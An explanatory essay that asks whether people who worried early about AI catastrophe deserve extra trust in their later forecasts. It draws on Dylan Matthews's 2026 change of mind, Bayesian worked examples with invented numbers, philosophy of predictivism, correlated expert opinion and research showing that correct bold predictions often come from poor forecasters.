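# Does having been early about AI risk show reliable judgment?

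## What is the argument for trusting people who were early about AI risk?

"AI risk" usually means the ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. For decades only a few people worried about this in public, and most computer scientists ignored them or thought them a little silly. AI has since become far more capable, and the worry has gone mainstream. Some observers now conclude that the early worriers' opinions about what comes next deserve more weight than other people's, because they saw something very large coming when almost nobody else did.

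Matthews (2026) reaches that conclusion in *The AI people have been right a lot*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on April 15, 2026. Dylan Matthews was a journalist at Vox and the Washington Post for more than a decade, and he got the question wrong himself in 2015, when he wrote a worried article about the people he now trusts.

### The 2015 conference and the change of mind

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and calculation, how money or effort can do the most good. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews reported on the movement's Effective Altruism Global conference, held at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from July 31 to August 2, 2015. He had known the movement mainly through its campaigns for farm animals and through people who took well-paid jobs to donate to global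 health charities. Talk of AI dominated the weekend. The main panel, on AI takeover, included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, and most of Matthews's conversations were about it too. He reported that several attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with AI risk.

He thought the movement was making a mistake, and his reasons were not foolish. The technology did not exist. Computer scientists seemed to have persuaded one another that the best way to save the world was to fund computer science. The obvious remedy was more AI research, which might itself bring the disaster closer. (*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* replied that much of the work was political or strategic, and that the technical part aimed to get safety ahead of raw capability.)

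Bostrom had estimated that the future might hold 10⁵² human lives. If so, even a minute cut in the chance of extinction would do more good than any amount of poverty relief. Matthews, in a passage reprinted in Ball (2021), *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, objected that the same logic would oblige you to pay a wizard who demanded $10 to save humanity with a spell. He also pointed out that people were making the probabilities up. If a donation cuts the odds of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation, but if the cut is nearly fifty powers of ten smaller, it saves a tiny fraction of one life. Matthews saw no way to tell which probability was closer to the truth. Scott Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that nobody should ever use probabilities as small as the lower one, and that the AI risk movement did not rest its case on such calculations.

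The argument for trusting people who were early about AI risk depends partly on why they were concerned. Someone who supports AI safety work because they think any risk above zero justifies it has not made a forecast, so later progress in AI can't show that they are good at forecasting.

Eleven years later, Matthews calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He says his mistake was to dismiss a possibility the 2015 crowd was open to, that AI would improve quickly, had a good chance of upending social and economic life, and was therefore among the most important things a person could work on. Several people he met that weekend bet their careers on that possibility, and he thinks the bet turned out very well. He does not say he should have accepted the crowd's estimates of the danger, on which its members disagreed then and still disagree.

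He traces the error to two habits. First, he treated the silence of institutions as evidence. He assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Second, he disliked futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people required too much imagination. In the summer of 2015, neither OpenAI nor the transformer, the design behind today's language models, existed. The case for worry had to rely on abstract reasoning and extrapolation, and he was surprised that these worked.

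Matthews then says that he now trusts "this specific community" of early predictors "much, much more", and he cites some accurate recent forecasts from people in or near it. The two bad habits alone don't justify this trust. Learning that institutional silence is a poor filter teaches a person about institutions. It is a reason to give odd-sounding claims a hearing, but not a reason to think that whoever made this one is good at making others.

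The new trust has changed Matthews's thinking fairly modestly. He still thinks forecasts of 30% annual economic growth are unlikely to come true, but he now treats them with "extreme skepticism" instead of dismissing them. He does not expect AI-run robot factories in the desert any time soon, but he will listen to anyone who makes the case. He models this attitude on how other historians received Edward Keenan, who argued that the great break in modern Russian history was the collectivization of farming from 1928, not the revolution of 1917. Even historians who thought Keenan was wrong could not think him a fool. Matthews goes further only on the current state of AI and AI policy, where he names two forecasters whose judgment he trusts a lot, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford.

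He cautions that trusting a whole community is a "blunt heuristic" and that this community's members disagree about a great deal. Similar speculation has also gone badly wrong, and his example is the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists most active in the 1990s.

His job also affects how to read the essay. He joined Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in December 2025, according to its staff page *Dylan Matthews*. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient Giving funds AI safety on a large scale, and the page for its AI fund, *Navigating Transformative AI*, lists more than 570 grants. Matthews works on a different fund, for abundance and economic growth, and he mentions his employer in the essay. But Claire Zabel, one of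 the three people he thanks for comments on a draft, helps lead the AI fund. These ties don't make his reasoning worse, but they mean he isn't a disinterested convert.

### Other people who changed their minds

The same organization had published an earlier version of the argument ten years before, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had first heard about AI risk in 2007 and had assumed that an idea with so few expert backers must face strong counterarguments that the experts weren't bothering to voice. Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms from other AI researchers weak. He concluded that the strong counterarguments he had assumed never existed. He went from seeing AI risk as a "strange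 obsession" to seeing it as a case of "genuine early insight", and he resolved to put more weight on arguments that this community took seriously.

Karnofsky added that the case was far from settled. He was writing six years before ChatGPT, so he credited the early worriers mostly because their argument had stood up well to critics, while Matthews credits them because of what AI went on to do. Karnofsky also reported that key staff at the field's two main institutes generally expected to defend probabilities of at least 1% or at least 10% for the scenarios that concerned them, rather than relying on minute ones, which means they had at least made a forecast.

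Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, made much the same mistake as Matthews but drew a different lesson. In a 2009 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger, Aaronson said that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. He admits the error in *On being wrong about AI*, a December 2023 blog post, but points out that Yudkowsky had not foreseen that progress would come from making neural networks bigger. Aaronson concludes that ignorance about the future is no excuse for assuming that everything will stay roughly the same, a rule that applies to one's own thinking and doesn't give anyone else extra authority.

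Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher, described the alternative in a comment under the post. He wrote that some of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions seemed to rest on little more than extending exponential curves, yet many had come true, and Kurzweil had done better than he had. So Norvig trusted Kurzweil's predictions more than his own. This is pure deference, which means moving your belief towards another person's because of who holds it, apart from the reasons they give. Someone who reads Bostrom's book and finds the argument convincing is not deferring to Bostrom.

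### Who was early, and about what

People worried about machines taking over before computers existed. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and in 1951 Alan Turing expected them eventually to take control. Histories of the modern idea often start with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes alongside Turing during the war. In 1965 Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine would design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky began writing about such a future in 1996, at seventeen, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and he co-founded that institute in 2000. Bostrom was publishing on the danger within a few years. By 2015 more people had joined them, but the field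 was still tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, at about $1 million each, and mentioned a $10 million gift from Musk to a third organization.

All of these people were early to the claim that AI would be enormously important, but fewer were early to the claim that it was dangerous, and some of those came to it later than their first writings suggest. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, draws attention to the first sentence of Good's paper, where Good wrote that the survival of humanity depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good was decades ahead in seeing how much such machines would matter, but he wanted one soon and raised the danger only in a proviso that the machine be docile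 enough to tell us how to control it. Good's longtime assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The mission of Yudkowsky's institute also changed, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. Kurzweil was early too, and he expects things to go well.

The choice of date matters just as much. Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris had not yet turned to AI safety full-time when Matthews met them in 2015, and they are latecomers if the cutoff is 2005. Aaronson counts as early if the cutoff is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, since he had changed his mind during the pandemic and put up with ridicule for it.

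An early mover is someone who publicly treated advanced AI as hugely important or dangerous before most experts did. The label means little without a date and a claim. Some early movers were originators, who worked out the arguments themselves, as Good did. Others were early adopters, who took the arguments from someone else, presumably including many of the people at the 2015 conference.

### The argument in steps

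Neither Matthews nor Karnofsky sets the reasoning out formally. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. At the time, few people saw that advanced AI would be hugely important and dangerous.
2. The people who saw it were right.
3. Seeing it took good judgment, and was not just a matter of luck, temperament or knowing the right people.
4. That good judgment carries over to later questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is and what to do about it.

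Therefore the early movers' views on those later questions deserve extra weight.

"Extra weight" can mean very different things. At its weakest, it means that these people deserve a hearing. That takes an evening's reading, and the case for it hardly needs the premise about good judgment, since dismissing them once proved to be a serious mistake.

A stronger conclusion is that the early movers' near-term forecasts about AI deserve weight, such as how capable next year's systems will be or how much companies will spend on them. This does require the early movers to have some skill, but an outsider can check that from their track records. A track record is all of a person's checkable past predictions, including the misses. If it is long enough, you can also judge calibration, which is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated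 forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen.

In its strongest form, the argument is that you should adopt the early movers' probabilities of catastrophe and their plans for preventing it. But estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary enormously. Aaronson once gave about a 2% chance that a superintelligent AI destroys all humans, and explained, tongue in cheek, that he had averaged his friends' views. His friends among the rationalists, an online community with close ties to the AI risk world, would consider about 50% sane, while his other friends would say about 0.1%. He took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two multiplied together. If he had given the rationalists three quarters of the weight instead of half, the same method would have produced about 11%. Someone with no view of their own could therefore arrive at anything from 0.1%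 to 50%, depending only on whom they chose to trust. No one can check such an estimate in time for the check to be useful.

The main objections concern different premises. Critics can dispute the claim that few people saw the danger by pointing out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had shown dangerous machines to mass audiences decades before 2015. They can also object that AI's progress supports what the early movers said about its importance, but that the catastrophe has not happened and it is still unknown whether one will. Finally, they can question whether a correct prediction shows good judgment, since some bold predictions will come true by chance if enough people make them, and a correct prediction can rest on bad reasons. One reader told Aaronson that Yudkowsky had been "right for the wrong reasons".

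The strongest conclusion depends most on the remaining premise, that the judgment carries over. Someone who was early could be good at foreseeing a technology but poor at deciding what to do about it. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, henryaj argues that many people who feared advanced AI later took key jobs at the companies building it and helped develop the methods that made it possible. henryaj concedes that all this might have happened without them.

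## How much should one correct early call raise trust in a person?

A correct early call is evidence of good judgment only to the extent that good judges were more likely than others to make it. If cranks and careful thinkers make a prediction equally often, its success doesn't help you tell them apart.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, so a 10% chance becomes odds of 1 to 9. You start with the odds that a person is a reliable judge and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the person is reliable than if they are not:

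odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that 10% of people are reliable judges, that AI turns out to be enormously important, and that 20% of the reliable judges said so early, compared with 2% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 2, or 10. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 10 gives odds of 10 to 9, so the chance that an early caller is a reliable judge rises from 10% to about 53%.

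Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people are reliable judges, and 20 of them make the correct early call. Of the other 900, 18 also make it, for a total of 38 early callers. An early caller is then about five times as likely to be a reliable judge as someone picked at random from the 1,000, but nearly half of the early callers are not reliable judges.

Suppose reliable judges get a new yes-or-no question right 80% of the time and other people get it right 55% of the time. This assumes for now that the same people are reliable on both questions, which is doubtful. A person picked at random will be right 57.5% of the time (0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 55%), and an early caller about 68% of the time (0.53 × 80% + 0.47 × 55%). The improvement is modest because a reliable judge's edge is only 25 points and only about half of early callers are reliable judges.

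Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance of being true, and an early caller tells you it is true. If early callers are right 68% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and you have no other reason to change your mind, you should raise your estimate to about 19%. A random person's word would have raised it to 13%. The early caller deserves extra weight, but you should still think the claim is probably false.

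The example also shows that missing the call is only weak evidence against a person's judgment. Of the 100 reliable judges, 80 said nothing. They are among the 962 people who missed the call, so missing it lowers a person's chance of being reliable only from 10% to about 8%.

The result depends heavily on how many people without good judgment made the same call. Only that number changes in this table:

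| Other people who make the call | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an early caller is reliable | Early caller's accuracy on the later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 92% | 78% |
| 1% | 20 | 69% | 72% |
| 2% | 10 | 53% | 68% |
| 6% | 3.3 | 27% | 62% |
| 20% | 1 | 10% | 57.5% |

Describing a call loosely can easily move it down this table. Hardly anyone could have predicted by accident that a particular kind of AI would reach a particular ability by a particular year, but much of the audience for *The Terminator* predicted that machines might one day be dangerous.

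A second correct call, as rare as the first and made for separate reasons, would multiply the odds by 10 again and bring the chance that the person is reliable to 92%. If someone predicts that AI will be important and also that companies will spend a lot of money on it, the second prediction adds little evidence because it largely follows from the first. Wrong predictions lower the odds, which matters when judging someone who predicts an upheaval every year.

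### Why success can count in favor of the predictor

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree about something the layperson can't judge. He considers the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias and track records, and thinks track records may be the best evidence. But someone who can't answer the questions seems unable to tell which expert answered them correctly. Goldman replies that a question can be hard now and easy later. In 2000, it took special knowledge to say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson can then give credit to whoever predicted correctly.

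AI's importance has become visible in much the same way. But Goldman describes a person who is right repeatedly, and he stresses questions with a huge number of possible answers. A doctor has to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a craft on the Moon had to find a series of steps that worked among indefinitely many that didn't. Luck is a poor explanation for such successes. "Will AI be hugely important?" is much closer to a yes-or-no question, and each person can be right about it only once.

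Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use Goldman's test in a live dispute, where they most need it. Each side says that the other's past successes were not real or are not relevant, and it takes an expert to tell who is right. If a track record plainly settled the matter, he argues, people would already have used it and the dispute would be over. With AI risk, it is now hard to deny that the people who were early were right at least about AI's importance, but people disagree about whether that success is relevant to the chance of catastrophe.

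In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Eric Christian Barnes imagines choosing between two financial advisers. Both can explain in detail why prices moved as they did over the past five years, but only one gave the explanation before the five years began. Many people would hire that adviser. The general view, which philosophers call predictivism, is that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it.

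Many philosophers also find predictivism absurd, because it makes the support for a theory depend on the biography of whoever thought of it. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Barnes, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sets out the economist John Maynard Keynes's explanation for predictivism's appeal. People who propose a hypothesis before they see the data usually have some earlier reason for it, and that reason provides the extra support. If they were merely guessing, guessing first adds no support.

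Barnes's own account also centers on those earlier reasons. When a credible person commits to a theory before the evidence is available, onlookers can infer that the person has background beliefs that favor it, even if they don't know what those beliefs are. If the prediction then comes true, the background beliefs gain support, and so do other conclusions that rest on them.

If this is right, a successful prediction should raise trust only in the beliefs behind it and in other forecasts that depend on them. For example, someone might have expected powerful AI because they believed that computing would keep getting cheaper and that enough of it would produce intelligence. Their success supports those two beliefs. It gives hardly any support to their belief that a powerful machine would turn on its makers, if they hold that belief on different grounds. A successful prediction also gives less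 support to the person's reasons if the outcome came about partly through something they had not considered. Aaronson makes this kind of complaint when he says that Yudkowsky had not foreseen the role of bigger neural networks.

A reader who can weigh the reasons directly has less need of the person's track record. The philosopher Roger White, whose view the encyclopedia entry also covers, thinks the record never becomes quite worthless, because even well-informed people can't be sure how reliably they weigh evidence. A run of successful predictions would give them some evidence about that.

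The entry describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so some hidden method is a far better explanation than luck. But a single correct prediction only doubles the odds that the person has a perfect method. If you believed that one person in a million could foresee coin tosses, you would need to see someone predict about twenty in a row correctly before you thought it as likely as not that they could.

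### Telling good reasoning from good luck

White compares a theorist to an archer, whose single hit may come from good aim or from luck. Knowing more about how the archer was shooting helps show which it was. Some facts about an early AI call help in the same way, because they affect how many people without good judgment would have made the same call in the same circumstances.

The most useful evidence for judging an early call is a set of reasons published at the time. Anyone can check whether the reasons were good given what people knew then, and whether things happened for those reasons. Without them you have only the person's memory, and people who turn out to be right tend to remember their reasons as better than they were. Published reasons can also lower your opinion of a person, because a correct forecast that followed from a bad argument was lucky, however early it was.

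Staking a career or a large sum of money on the view is also some reason to trust a person more. Plenty of people with no particular judgment will say at a party that machines will take over, but far fewer will give up a good job over it. Still, a stake mostly shows sincerity. Members of doomsday sects have sold their houses, so selecting for people who made sacrifices filters out the casual believers but not the zealous ones.

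How much an early call should raise trust also depends on what the person stood to gain in reputation. Barnes notes that people can face social pressure to endorse a theory whatever its merits, which is one reason to be suspicious of those who endorse it after it has succeeded. Someone who worried about AI in a computer science department in 2005 was probably not trying to impress colleagues. But it matters whose opinion the person cared about. At the 2015 conference that Matthews attended, someone who took AI risk seriously was agreeing with much of the room, even if people elsewhere would have laughed at the idea.

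Money can also bias people's conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In 2015 the budgets for work on AI risk were tiny, so few people can have adopted the view for the salary. Today the field has large funders and many jobs. What an early mover said before that funding arrived is therefore better evidence about their judgment than what they say now.

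Temperament is harder to allow for. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Yudkowsky himself suggested that some people have a lasting willingness to state unpopular views, so someone who holds one such view is likelier to hold others. For example, he thought people who believe explosives brought down the World Trade Center are probably likelier than average to believe in homeopathy. He had no experiment to cite, but the idea is plausible, and it makes being early weaker evidence of good judgment. Someone who enjoys disagreeing with experts will be early to a few truths but will also accept many falsehoods. One can check for this by looking at the person's other unpopular views, including those unrelated to AI.

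### Originators and early adopters

Credulity can also make a person early. Buck Shlegeris, one of the people Matthews met in 2015, describes his own case in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), an Effective Altruism Forum post about the thinking behind a workshop he was running. He recalls first being convinced by roughly this argument: superintelligence would be a big deal, and it isn't clear how to choose a good goal for one, so it might be valuable to try to work that out. He says he was "instantly credulous". Ten years later he still believed the conclusion, and he does not blame himself for a way of thinking that had worked out fine.

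Shlegeris does think he made a mistake in not noticing how much of the argument was missing. When he was convinced, he hadn't considered that AI might become powerful gradually, which would make a sudden catastrophe less likely, or that some other technology might transform the world first. Nor had he considered that it might be too early to do useful technical work on safety when nobody knew what kind of AI to prepare for. He thinks there are good answers to all of these objections. He compares his belief to an unfinished proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, where you can type "sorry" in place of a step and the program will carry on as if you had proved it. He doesn't mind relying on unproved steps, as long as you know where they are.

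So Shlegeris was early, and correct at least about AI's importance, but by his own account his conversion showed little about his judgment. A person who accepts a good argument instantly might have accepted a bad one just as fast. (The post itself is better evidence in his favor, since few people go back and look for the holes in an argument that they still believe.)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that worry about AI is common in a circle of friends, where 80% of the reliable judges and 60% of the others take it up. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, so learning that someone took up the worry raises the chance that they are reliable from 10% to about 13%, compared with 53% in the original example, even though the people in both examples were equally early and equally right.

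An early call is better evidence of judgment in someone who originated the argument than in someone who adopted it, because the originator had nobody to copy. It takes some ability to construct a new argument that survives decades of criticism. But people construct odd new arguments all the time, and most of the wrong ones disappear unrecorded, so the originators still remembered today were probably right more often than originators in general. Originators also have more pride invested in the idea than adopters do.

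Adopting someone else's view can also take judgment. Goldman describes a listener who agrees with another person only after thinking of objections that person never considered and finding that they fail. Karnofsky came fairly close to this, since he came round only after weighing what the critics said. If the argument had been bad, he had a decent chance of noticing. The same can't be said of someone who simply trusted their friends, as Shlegeris reports doing when he chose which causes to support. *Epistemic deference*, an online note, quotes him as saying "I just made friends with people whose cause prioritization I trust" and let them convince him. Even then, picking the right friends may show some skill. The note suggests choosing whom to defer to by closely checking a random part of their argument, or by looking at how their bets and predictions have turned out, and someone who did that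 deserves some credit.

### How many early voices are there?

Copying also affects how much weight to give the early movers as a group. The fact that dozens of people saw the importance of AI in advance, rather than just one, is less impressive if they copied the view from each other. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but once you have heard the guru, you learn nothing more by polling the followers.

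He shows why with Bayes' rule. Suppose Ann believes a claim and then Bob comes to believe it too. The likelihood ratio for the two of them together is the ratio for Ann alone, multiplied by a ratio for Bob:

P(Bob agrees with Ann, if the claim is true) ÷ P(Bob agrees with Ann, if the claim is false)

If Bob is equally likely to agree with Ann whether she is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. This can be true even if he agrees with her only 40% of the time. His agreement supports her claim only if he would have been less likely to agree had she been wrong.

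Most real groups fall somewhere between a guru's followers and a set of strangers. A standard formula covers the cases in between. If n people each make an estimate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, then together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives this from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average would scatter if you could repeat the exercise. If one person's estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. When the errors correlate, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n instead. The formula gives the number of independent people whose average would scatter just as much.

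With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Increasing the group to a thousand still gives slightly less than 2, because the formula can never exceed 1/r. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the same limit for a large group of equally good experts who state probabilities. Clemen and Winkler had already called such limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

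A correlation of 0.5 takes a lot of copying. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) models people who sometimes adopt the view of a shared opinion leader and otherwise think independently. If everyone, including the leader, is equally competent, the correlation between two people's views is the square of the probability that each one copies. To reach 0.5, they must copy about 71% of the time. If they copy half the time, the correlation is 0.25, and 20 people provide as much evidence as about 3.5 independent people.

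The formula applies to averages, such as the mean of several people's estimates of when some kind of AI will arrive. Majority votes can behave differently. *The Phases of Hierarchy* describes a group whose members all copy one shared opinion on some occasions and all think separately on the rest. When they think separately, the majority vote still benefits fully from the group's size, however large the group is.

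Agreement alone doesn't prove that anyone copied. Two careful people who look at the same facts will often reach the same answer because it is correct, and under the formula their agreement counts for less only if they tend to be wrong together. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly the early movers' errors correlate, but there is reason to suspect a high correlation, since many of them read the same few writers and went to the same events. Even Turing and Good, two of the earliest, had worked together. A commenter replying to Shlegeris's post pointed out that if a community is systematically wrong about something, its longest-standing members will tend to have the worst opinions on it, and nobody inside will notice because everyone shares those opinions.

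An outsider will struggle to tell healthy trust from herding, because doing so takes detailed knowledge of the field. Levy points out that climate scientists' opponents regularly accuse them of groupthink, and that scientists do depend on one another all the time, mostly for good reasons.

The discount applies equally to the people who dismissed AI risk. In 2005 they vastly outnumbered those who worried about it, but many had probably never examined the argument and dismissed it because no respectable colleague took it seriously. If so, their errors were also highly correlated, and their numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. Goldman accepts that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of each other, so the views of a few people who had each worked through the question could have been better evidence than those of a whole profession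 that hadn't.

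## Do people who foresee one big change tend to be good forecasters?

The worked example assumed that people with good judgment are more likely than others to make a correct early call. But some people with poor judgment constantly make bold predictions, and when one comes true, they look much like people with foresight.

Jerker Denrell of Warwick Business School and Christina Fang of New York University's Stern School of Business argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting a rare, extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They derive this result from a formal model, then compare it with two laboratory experiments and with forecasts that professional economists gave the Wall Street Journal.

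### Why overreacting produces hits

Extreme events are rare, and one striking clue usually isn't enough to outweigh that, so a forecaster who uses all the available information will seldom predict them. A forecaster who goes by instinct or overreacts to clues will predict extreme events much more often, and is therefore more likely to have predicted the one that happens. Awards for forecaster of the year could go to "a procession of cranks", according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary of the research.

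An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose inflation averages 3%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each year two forecasters see a clue equal to the true figure plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of one point. Half of the clue's variance is noise, so the best forecast is halfway between 3% and the clue. The careful forecaster predicts that midpoint, while the overreactor predicts the same figure as the clue.

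Inflation goes above 5% in about one year in 44. In those years, the overreactor forecasts inflation above 5% about 64% of the time. The careful forecaster does so only about 6% of the time, because a careful forecast goes above 5% only when the clue is above 7%. Anyone who looks only at those years will think the overreactor is ten times as good.

Over all years, though, the overreactor's typical error is 1 point, compared with 0.7 for the careful forecaster. Only about 18% of the overreactor's forecasts above 5% come true, compared with 61% of the careful forecaster's. An extreme forecast from a careful forecaster is therefore well worth hearing, but you can't tell from one correct extreme forecast whether the person who made it is careful or overreacts.

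### What the economists' forecasts showed

In the Wall Street Journal data on interest rates and inflation, the economists who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, Denrell told Harvard Business Review (*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, 2013). The analyst who correctly called the most unusual events, six of them, had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the other experts. Fang said the pattern held for extremely good outcomes as well as extremely bad ones (remarks reprinted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang on experts who make bold economic predictions*).

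In its account of the research, Warwick Business School gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists who predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He reasoned that if people would pay that much, there had to be money around. In the two periods before this success, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

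The laboratory experiments had similar results. People whose wild bets paid off were on average the worst predictors, though others remembered them for their hits. Denrell thinks the traits that lead to a successful outlying prediction, such as a tolerance for risk and for being the odd one out, usually lead to misses too. Outside the laboratory, people also have an incentive to make outrageous predictions, which get them on television.

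This is decent evidence that the mechanism exists but weak evidence of how large its effect is. A critic on the markets website Daily Speculations complained that the Wall Street Journal data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the study used a measure of success he had never seen. An average forecaster could easily get two rankings as bad as Sohn's, and the analyst with six hits is one person. Denrell told Harvard Business Review that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all", but three years of forecasts can't establish a claim that strong.

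These economists forecast the same few numbers over and over, so anyone with a taste for extremes had many chances to be right. The early warnings about AI, by contrast, were not picked from a long series of similar forecasts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky each spent decades on one subject. Some of the people who were early also gave probabilities instead of flat predictions. Someone who gives an upheaval a 10% chance is much harder to accuse of overreacting than someone who announces that it is coming, although they also earn less credit if it comes.

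A single correct forecast can still be luck, however, and there are no further forecasts to show whether it was. Denrell contrasts sprinting, where nobody reaches an Olympic final without skill, with trading stocks, where results vary so much that unskilled people sometimes get rich. Forecasting a technology decades ahead seems closer to trading.

The early movers' published reasons help more. Sohn also gave his reason, and readers can easily see that one company's expensive jeans are weak evidence about prices across the United States. Even a well-developed outlook doesn't by itself show that someone forecasts well. Denrell grants that Nassim Taleb, the writer known for his warnings about rare shocks, is thoughtful and seems to have a coherent philosophy, but wonders whether everyone has been misled by a few correct predictions. He doesn't have this doubt about the election forecaster Nate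 Silver, who got all 50 states right in 2012 without saying anything very bold.

Denrell also says that people who thought Elvis or the Beatles would fail were probably being sensible, given the data they had. Someone who had predicted that the Beatles would outsell every other artist would have been right without good grounds. Computer scientists who dismissed powerful AI in 2005 could also have been sensible, but that depends on how good the arguments were at the time, which we can't determine from AI's later success.

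### Scoring forecasts only after the event

Just before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, an economist named Wolff told a reporter that the bursting of the housing bubble would lead to a long slump, global chaos and a loss of American faith in capitalism. Wolff was a Marxist, so the reporter didn't call other economists to check, according to the reporter's own account, carried by the public radio station WBAA (2012). After the crash, people looked for past predictions of doom that had come true, and found them on the left and the right.

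Looking for people who foresaw one big change has a built-in bias, which *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates with a simulation. If people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe has happened, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy, and an honest forecaster has to choose between being accurate and looking good.

In the simulation, each outcome is the sum of two random parts, a smaller one that a skilled forecaster can know in advance and a larger one that nobody can. The outcomes average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The skilled forecaster predicts the knowable part. A second forecaster always predicts the long-run average, zero. The third, whom Lerch and colleagues call the extremist, takes the skilled forecast and adds 2.5 to it every time, which is deliberately absurd. They ran 10,000 rounds:

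| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all the rounds, but the best among the highest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, and most of that comes from the part nobody could know, so the skilled forecaster typically predicts only about 0.7. Adding 2.5 makes the extremist's predictions too high, but by less than the skilled forecaster's are too low.

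Matthews's change of mind follows this pattern, since he went back to the 2015 conference because AI had taken off. If progress had stalled in 2016, he would have had little reason to write about the people he met there, and their mistake would not have hurt their reputations. The same applies to almost everyone who now praises the early movers. The problem comes from judging them after AI took off, so it arises even if every early mover was careful and honest.

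How much a correct prediction shows about skill depends on how predictable the outcome was. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of the outcome large enough, the skilled forecaster did better even among the extreme outcomes. The earliest correct predictions are therefore the hardest to interpret. By 2021, anyone who predicted large gains from bigger language models had several years of steady improvement as evidence. In 2000 there was much less evidence, so a correct prediction from that year is more striking but could also owe more to luck.

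The remedy is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses the example of checking whether a financial crisis came in about 10% of the years for which a forecaster gave a 10% chance of one. For someone who was early about AI risk, this would mean listing every technology they expected to transform the world and counting how many did. One person rarely makes enough such predictions for a good estimate, but even a short list is better evidence than a single success.

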